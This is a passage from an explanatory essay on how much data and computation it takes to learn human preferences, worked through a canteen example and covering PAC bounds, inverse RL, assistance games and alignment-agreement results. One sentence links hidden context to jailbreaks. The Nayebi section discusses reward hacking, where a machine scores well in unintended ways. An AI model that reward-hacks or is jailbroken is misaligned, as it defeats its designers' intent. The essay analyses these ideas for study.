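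*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this the problem of *hidden context*, which arises whenever people base their judgements on something the learner can't see. The allergy and the length of the queue on the days Nadia avoided soup are both examples. The paper connects hidden context to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. It proposes learning a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign that something is missing, and the designers can then have the system avoid options that might be very bad for some people.

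The paper leaves open when this method estimates the range accurately, and comparisons alone are sometimes not enough to tell. If each customer compares curry and soup once and 80% choose curry, customers may have different preferences, or they may share the same preferences but choose inconsistently. Comparing more dishes can reveal differences in preferences. Suppose a third of the customers rank curry above soup above salad, a third rank soup above salad above curry, and a third rank salad above curry above soup. Two thirds then prefer curry to soup, two thirds prefer soup to salad, and two thirds prefer salad to curry. No single set of utilities can produce this pattern, and the best fit gives all three dishes the same utility. But other mixtures of customers produce data that a single set of utilities fits perfectly.

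Recording who gave each answer and asking everyone several times would show whether the answers vary because customers firmly disagree with each other or because individual customers change their minds. It would still not show how much the choice matters to each customer, because a customer with an allergy and one with a mild but steady preference would both choose soup every time. To tell them apart, the program would have to offer them gambles, as in the lasagne procedure, which takes many more questions per person.

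## How much data and computation preference learning needs

The canteen can question each customer at only a limited number of lunches. Even if every candidate utility function is computable and the program has the right model of how Nadia chooses, the program still needs enough data to tell the candidates apart and enough computing power to work out what each one predicts.

### Counting the candidates

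PAC stands for *probably approximately correct*, a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees Nadia's answers to m randomly drawn questions, then must predict her answers to new questions and get at most a fraction ε of them wrong. There must be some m for which the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever preference in the class Nadia has and whatever distribution the questions are drawn from.

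If the class is finite, a short calculation gives a sufficient m. A candidate that gets more than a fraction ε of questions wrong matches all m answers with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). With |H| candidates, the probability that any such candidate survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The amount of data needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and assumptions about the form of the preferences can greatly reduce that number. Suppose the program asks Nadia to compare pairs of meals, and its error rate must be at most 10% with 95% confidence.

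| Candidates | Orderings of 1,000 meals | Sufficient comparisons | The same for a million meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordering | 1,000!, a number with 2,568 digits | About 59,000 | About 128 million |
| Weighted sums of five features, such as price and spiciness | At most about 5 × 10²¹ | About 530 | About 1,100 |

There are infinitely many sets of weights for the five features, but they produce only a finite number of orderings of these meals. Each pair of meals divides the possible weights into those that score one meal higher and those that score the other higher. The 499,500 pairs cut the five-dimensional space of weights into at most 5 × 10²¹ regions, and all the weights in a region give the same ordering.

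The saving depends on having the right features. If Nadia avoids lamb on principle and no feature records which meals contain it, no set of weights can describe her preferences.

### When no number of choices is enough

With infinitely many options, the number of orderings is infinite and the formula no longer helps. Learning theorists instead use the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain it through a theorist who designs a questionnaire to support her theory and an editor who doubts the result. If every pattern of answers fits the theory, the questionnaire could never have refuted it. The VC dimension is the length of the longest such questionnaire. The number of samples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, the class is not PAC-learnable.

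Unrestricted orderings of infinitely many options have an infinite VC dimension, because for any number of pairs of meals with no meal in more than one pair, every combination of answers Nadia could give fits some ordering. The program therefore can't infer her answers about some pairs from her answers about others. If the questions come from 1,000 such pairs and the program has seen 100 of them, it can only guess about the other 900 and will be wrong on about 45% of all questions. No fixed number of observations is enough, because the questions could come from a larger set of pairs.

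A plausible restriction on preferences may not be enough to make them learnable. Suppose Nadia has an ideal level of chilli and likes a dish less the further it is from that level in either direction. The class of such *single-peaked* preferences has an infinite VC dimension. If she compares the mildest dish with the hottest, the second mildest with the second hottest, and so on towards the middle, any pattern of answers fits some single-peaked preference, because her answers about the outer pairs don't constrain her answers about the inner ones. If we also assume that she dislikes equal distances on either side equally, the VC dimension falls to 1. Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences as an example of a class with a finite VC dimension, but their argument wrongly assumes that if she prefers the milder of two dishes, her ideal must be milder than both, when it could lie between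 them.

Basu and Echenique's main results concern choices under uncertainty. Suppose Nadia chooses between vouchers whose value depends on which cook is on duty, and she doesn't know how likely each cook is to be on duty. How hard it is to learn her preferences depends on how she deals with this uncertainty.

- If she maximises expected value according to her own probabilities, the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of cooks. For 10 cooks, a data set of 11 choices is enough to put the theory at risk of refutation.
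- In *Choquet expected utility*, she gives a weight to every set of cooks, and the weights need not add up as probabilities do. The VC dimension then grows exponentially. More than 250 choices are necessary for 10 cooks and more than 180,000 for 20.
- In *max–min expected utility*, she considers a whole set of probability distributions and judges each voucher by its worst expected value, as Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agent does. With three or more cooks, the VC dimension is infinite.

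We can picture the max–min result with three cooks. Each probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and Nadia's set of distributions is a convex region inside it. Her choice between a voucher and a fixed payment shows whether the region lies entirely on one side of a line. Suppose we take a disc and draw any number of lines, each cutting a separate sliver off its edge. The remaining region is convex whichever slivers we remove, so every pattern of answers is possible. With two cooks, the region is an interval with two endpoints, and the preferences are learnable.

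Economists introduced the Choquet and max–min models because people's choices often contradict expected utility. A more realistic model can therefore need much more data to fit, but it can need little data if it has few parameters. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) studies how people weigh payments over T periods. If each period can have any weight, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. For more structured models of discounting, it is about log T. Over 250 working days, that is about 8 instead of about 250.

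No program can check in general whether a proposed class is learnable. According to *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021), deciding whether a computable class has finite VC dimension is Σ₂-complete, so the problem is not even limit computable. As with Rice's theorem, mathematicians can still prove the answer for particular classes, including all the ones above.

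### Learning from purchases

The same flexibility is also a problem when the program learns from purchases instead of direct comparisons. Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that if any increasing utility function explains a finite log of purchases, a concave, piecewise linear one does too. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) stress that explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. They cite a 2006 proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that if the utility function can be any increasing function, no finite number of purchases is enough for useful predictions under every distribution of prices and budgets, however much computing power the learner has. Beigman and Vohra also showed that a finite number is enough if a condition on the utility functions rules out large jumps.

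Zadimoghaddam and Roth therefore consider linear utility functions, in which each good has a fixed value per unit. Suppose up to a kilogram each of rice and beans is available every day. If rice costs £2, beans cost £3 and Nadia buys more rice than beans, then rice gives her at least as much value per pound spent, so a kilogram of rice is worth at least 2/3 as much to her as a kilogram of beans. On another day, rice costs £4, beans cost £3 and she buys more beans, so rice is worth at most 4/3 as much as beans. The program can now predict which she will favour whenever the ratio of rice's price to beans' price is outside this range.

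Their algorithm keeps such a range for every pair of goods. It can make a mistake only when a price ratio falls inside one of the ranges, and enough random purchases make this unlikely for all the pairs together. If n is the number of goods and δ is both the permitted error rate and the permitted chance of failure, it needs on the order of

n² · ln(n²/δ) / δ

purchases. For 12 goods and δ = 0.1, this is about 10,500, ignoring constant factors.

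*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduced the number of purchases needed to the order of d/ε for d goods, or about 120 in the same example. It also proved that no method can do better except by constant or logarithmic factors. Its method treats a utility function as d weights and finds the smallest weights under which each observed purchase beats the alternatives by a fixed margin. About d of the purchases fully determine the result, so the rest serve as a test of it. The calculation is fast because it is a convex optimisation problem.

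They compare several classes of utility function, and also ask how many purchases a learner needs to find the utility function exactly if the learner can set the prices and budget. In the table, b is the number of bits in each parameter.

| Utility function | Purchases at random prices | Purchases at prices the learner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | bd |
| Value per unit falls in up to k steps for each good | kd/ε, if the learner knows where the steps are | bkd |
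| Constant elasticity of substitution, where one parameter controls how well goods replace each other | d/ε, if the learner knows that parameter | A fixed number |
| Goods useful only in fixed proportions | A fixed number | A fixed number |

The last row is the easiest to understand. If Nadia wants exactly two slices of bread for each slice of cheese, a single purchase reveals that ratio. Balcan and colleagues' results also cover shoppers who depart from the model in a small fraction of cases.

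### Learning rewards when choices affect the future

When each lunch affects later ones, the learner also needs to know what Nadia's actions lead to. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many samples this takes. They assume that Nadia is perfectly rational. Many reward functions can then explain her behaviour, so the learner must estimate the whole set of reward functions that make her policy optimal. Every reward function in the estimated set must be within ε of one in the true set, and vice versa.

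With S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, any learner needs on the order of

(H³ · S · A / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples in the worst case, and simply sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. If the effects of actions don't change over time, H² replaces H³. Each sample consists of the result of one action, in a state that the learner selects, and what Nadia would do there.

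Suppose the state records which of 12 dishes she ate yesterday and which of 10 levels her card balance is at, which gives 120 states. With 12 actions, a horizon of 20 days, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, their lower bound is about 3 million samples if the canteen works the same way every day, and about 30 million if it doesn't.

Almost all of these observations are needed to learn the environment. The main proof even assumes that the learner is given Nadia's policy. In the canteen, some effects of her actions are known in advance: today's order becomes yesterday's dish, and a lunch reduces the card balance by its price. If all the effects are known, the program only has to observe what she does in each state on each day, which takes 2,400 observations if she always does the same thing in the same situation. The formula contains S² because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of many possible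 next states accurately enough for the least favourable reward function.

An assumption that narrows the set of possible rewards can make estimation less stable. Suppose Nadia always takes the lift to the canteen. The lift gets her there before the queue forms 51% of the time, and the stairs 50% of the time. If her reward can depend only on when she arrives, she must like arriving early. But if a program learning her reward estimates the lift's probability as 49%, it concludes that she likes arriving late. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that an arbitrarily small error in the probabilities can produce a large error in the estimated rewards. The problem disappears if rewards can also depend on the action, because she might just like the lift.

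The canteen may have only a fixed log and be unable to choose which situations it observes. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports a 2023 result that H⁴S²C/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how poorly the log covers the relevant situations.

The number of states is usually the main obstacle. Sixty yes-or-no facts about a situation define more than 10¹⁸ states. In 2024, Filippo Lazzati, Mirco Mutti and Alberto Maria Metelli proved that a standard linear structure in the environment is not enough to efficiently estimate the full set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour. But if the learner only has to measure how well any given reward function fits that behaviour, the same structure makes the amount of data needed independent of the number of states.

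### Working out what someone would plan

A learner with enough data can still lack the computing power to use it. To test whether a reward function explains why Nadia ordered soup, the learner has to work out whether a rational person with that reward function would order it. This is as hard as planning, up to a factor of the number of actions, because a program that could check whether soup is an optimal order could check every other dish the same way and so find an optimal one. Finding some reward function that fits is easy, since a constant one makes every order optimal.

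Leike and Hutter cite a proof that planning in a fully observed Markov decision process is P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and parallel processors probably can't speed it up much. A program can do the calculation quickly for 120 states, but 10¹⁸ states are too many unless it can exploit some structure in the problem.

Hidden information makes planning much harder. In a *partially observable* process, the planner has to track how likely each possible hidden state is, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Leike and Hutter cite proofs that deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is both PSPACE-hard and solvable with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if actions can only reveal the hidden state and never change it. Choosing the best series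 of questions about Nadia's fixed tastes is a problem of this kind. A program can avoid the heaviest computation by accepting a good series, such as the one in the lasagne procedure, instead of the best.

An *assistance game* combines learning and planning. In the version that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine act together to maximise the same reward function, which only the person knows. Planning is generally much harder when two partners each have private information. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete even for a finite horizon, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But only the person has private information in an assistance game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this makes the game equivalent to a partially observable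 process with a single planner.

Suppose a coordinator sees everything except Nadia's reward function. The coordinator tells the program what to do and gives Nadia a rule that lists an action for each reward function she might have. With 10 possible reward functions and 12 dishes, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, such rules. Dhruv Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that the coordinator doesn't have to search them all, because Nadia can work out her best action separately for each reward function. This removes an exponential factor, but planning is still hard because the reward function is hidden.

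People also face these computational demands when they make decisions. Nadia probably doesn't solve PSPACE-complete problems when she chooses lunch, so a model in which she solves them perfectly is wrong as well as slow to run. The planners described earlier that stop short are more realistic and faster to simulate because they do less computation.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth discuss a 2011 proof by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman that every consistent purchase log has a utility function that explains it and is easy to maximise. But if a shopper maximised a utility function that is hard to maximise, no easy function could predict all her future purchases, because maximising the easy function would then solve a hard problem quickly.

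### Agreement between people and machines

In assistance games, the person and the machine start with the same beliefs about which reward functions are likely. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops this assumption and examines how much N people and machines must communicate before they agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world.

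The parties start with different beliefs and different information about the state. In each round, they announce the scores they expect, and each party uses the others' announcements to rule out states and update its beliefs. Suppose the objective is how well a new fish dish will suit Nadia. She announces 0.7 and the program announces 0.4. The program may infer from her number that she has tasted something similar, and she may infer from its number that the fish isn't fresh. The process ends when, for every objective and every pair of parties, the expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

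Nayebi's results give a range of costs that depends on how the parties communicate and how much they can compute.

| Setting | Cost, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method of communication, worst case | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Parties whose beliefs change gradually and who first establish common beliefs in a standard way | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their beliefs start |
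| An explicit method for parties with unlimited computing power | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| An explicit method for parties that estimate beliefs by sampling | Time that grows exponentially with D |

The number of objectives matters because in the worst case the parties have to settle each one separately. The number of states matters because they may have to reconcile their beliefs about every state.

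Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The first bound supports this only if the number of values is astronomically large, for example if every state of the world requires its own objective. With two parties, 1,000 values and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. The second bound is more worrying because it exceeds 50 million gigabytes with a single objective, 60 yes-or-no facts about the world and ν = 0.1.

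Disagreements about rare events take especially many samples to detect. If the program thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the fish is poisonous and Nadia has never considered the possibility, it takes about a million samples of the program's beliefs to discover the difference. Nayebi proves that no method based on this kind of sampling can avoid needing so many. Because the chance can be exponentially small in D, the number of samples needed in the worst case is exponential in D. But such a rare event hardly changes an average score between 0 and 1, so it matters mainly if the designers treat it as a separate objective.

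Nayebi also infers that "reward hacking", in which a machine earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem shows that the parties will fail to check some rare states, but it doesn't show that a machine will find and exploit them.

In another example, two parties with common beliefs, one objective and very loose tolerances make at most about 10 to the power 10¹³ calls to their basic routines, a limit far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This limit is for one method, so the parties may not need that many calls.

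Nayebi (2025), the first version of the paper, divides the ways around these barriers into strategies that avoid an explosion in the size of the task space and mechanisms that let coordination scale. The later version recommends agreeing on a small set of values. One candidate is *corrigibility*, which means that a machine accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi also suggests concentrating checks on situations where errors would be most harmful, and designing exchanges that exploit the structure of the task. For instance, if the value of a meal is a sum of contributions from 60 independent features, the parties can discuss 60 objectives with two states each instead of one objective with 10¹⁸ states. Linear utilities provide the same saving and depend on the same kind of assumption.

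All the parties in this framework can evaluate the objectives, and they disagree only about the state of the world. Nadia's program, however, still has to learn what its objective should be. The bounds therefore measure the resources needed to reconcile beliefs once the objectives are written down, so they underestimate the resources needed to learn values.

### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

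In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the stronger claim that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. In their proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can use any learning method and sample as many examples of people's behaviour in different situations as she likes. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might, but it only has to do noticeably better than chance.

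The proof builds on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara. He showed that it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to distinguish data whose labels a short program can predict perfectly from data whose labels no short program can predict much better than chance. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method that always worked, it would also solve this problem.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The proof shows that no fast method works for every distribution, but an engineer only needs a method that works for the distributions people produce. For example, a programmer could write a simulated customer that encrypts each day's menu with a secret key and orders soup if the result ends in 0. Nobody without the key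 could predict this customer's orders if the cipher is secure. But that doesn't show that Nadia's orders are hard to predict unless her choices resemble a cipher.

Guerzhoy argues that to repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and take into account the biases of particular learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. His objection is convincing, but it leaves open how hard the actual distribution of human behaviour is to learn.

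The hardness results in this section rely on different assumptions. The sample and communication bounds apply to the number of observations and bits needed, so a faster algorithm can't overturn them. The NEXP-completeness result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption either, because it has been proved that no NEXP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. But partially observable planning is hard only if P and PSPACE differ, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems quickly. Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions, but neither has been proved.

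Experiments provide some evidence about the distributions that people produce. In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) that they trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In all but one of the experiments they compared, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when they changed a task's cover story or structure.

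This is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning human choices is hopeless in practice. It does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about a method that always works. Laboratory tasks also cover only a tiny part of what people do. Centaur started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its 10 million choices are only part of the data it needed.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding later tested how Centaur makes its predictions by replacing the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. A person following the new instruction would always have picked A, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts and might fail when those patterns change.

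An earlier study shows the trade-off between data and assumptions more directly. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks to them. Networks constrained by psychological theories predicted best when there was little data, but less constrained networks predicted better as the data grew. We would expect this from the PAC bounds, since a richer class needs more examples but is more likely to contain a good description of the person.

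### What a good predictor still doesn't know

Most of the guarantees about purchases concern predictions, and a program can predict choices perfectly without learning the preferences behind them. Suppose rice always costs half as much as beans, and Nadia always buys rice first. The program soon predicts this without error and so meets the PAC standard. But her purchases show only that she values a kilogram of rice at least half as much as a kilogram of beans, so the program can't predict which she would buy first if the prices were equal. A learner that can set the prices itself can find the ratio between the two values in a few purchases, which is why the last column of Balcan and colleagues' table concerns the exact utility function.

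The gap is wider when people make mistakes, as in Shah and colleagues' grid experiments. Centaur outputs only the probability that a person will choose each option, so a more accurate version would reproduce people's errors more closely.

A good predictor could still remove most of the work of sampling for any method in this section. If it had an accurate model of Nadia's answers, the canteen's program could run 10,000 comparisons and gambles through the model overnight instead of asking her. But the model would predict cake whenever Nadia would choose it, so the 10,000 predictions would not show whether she wanted the cake.
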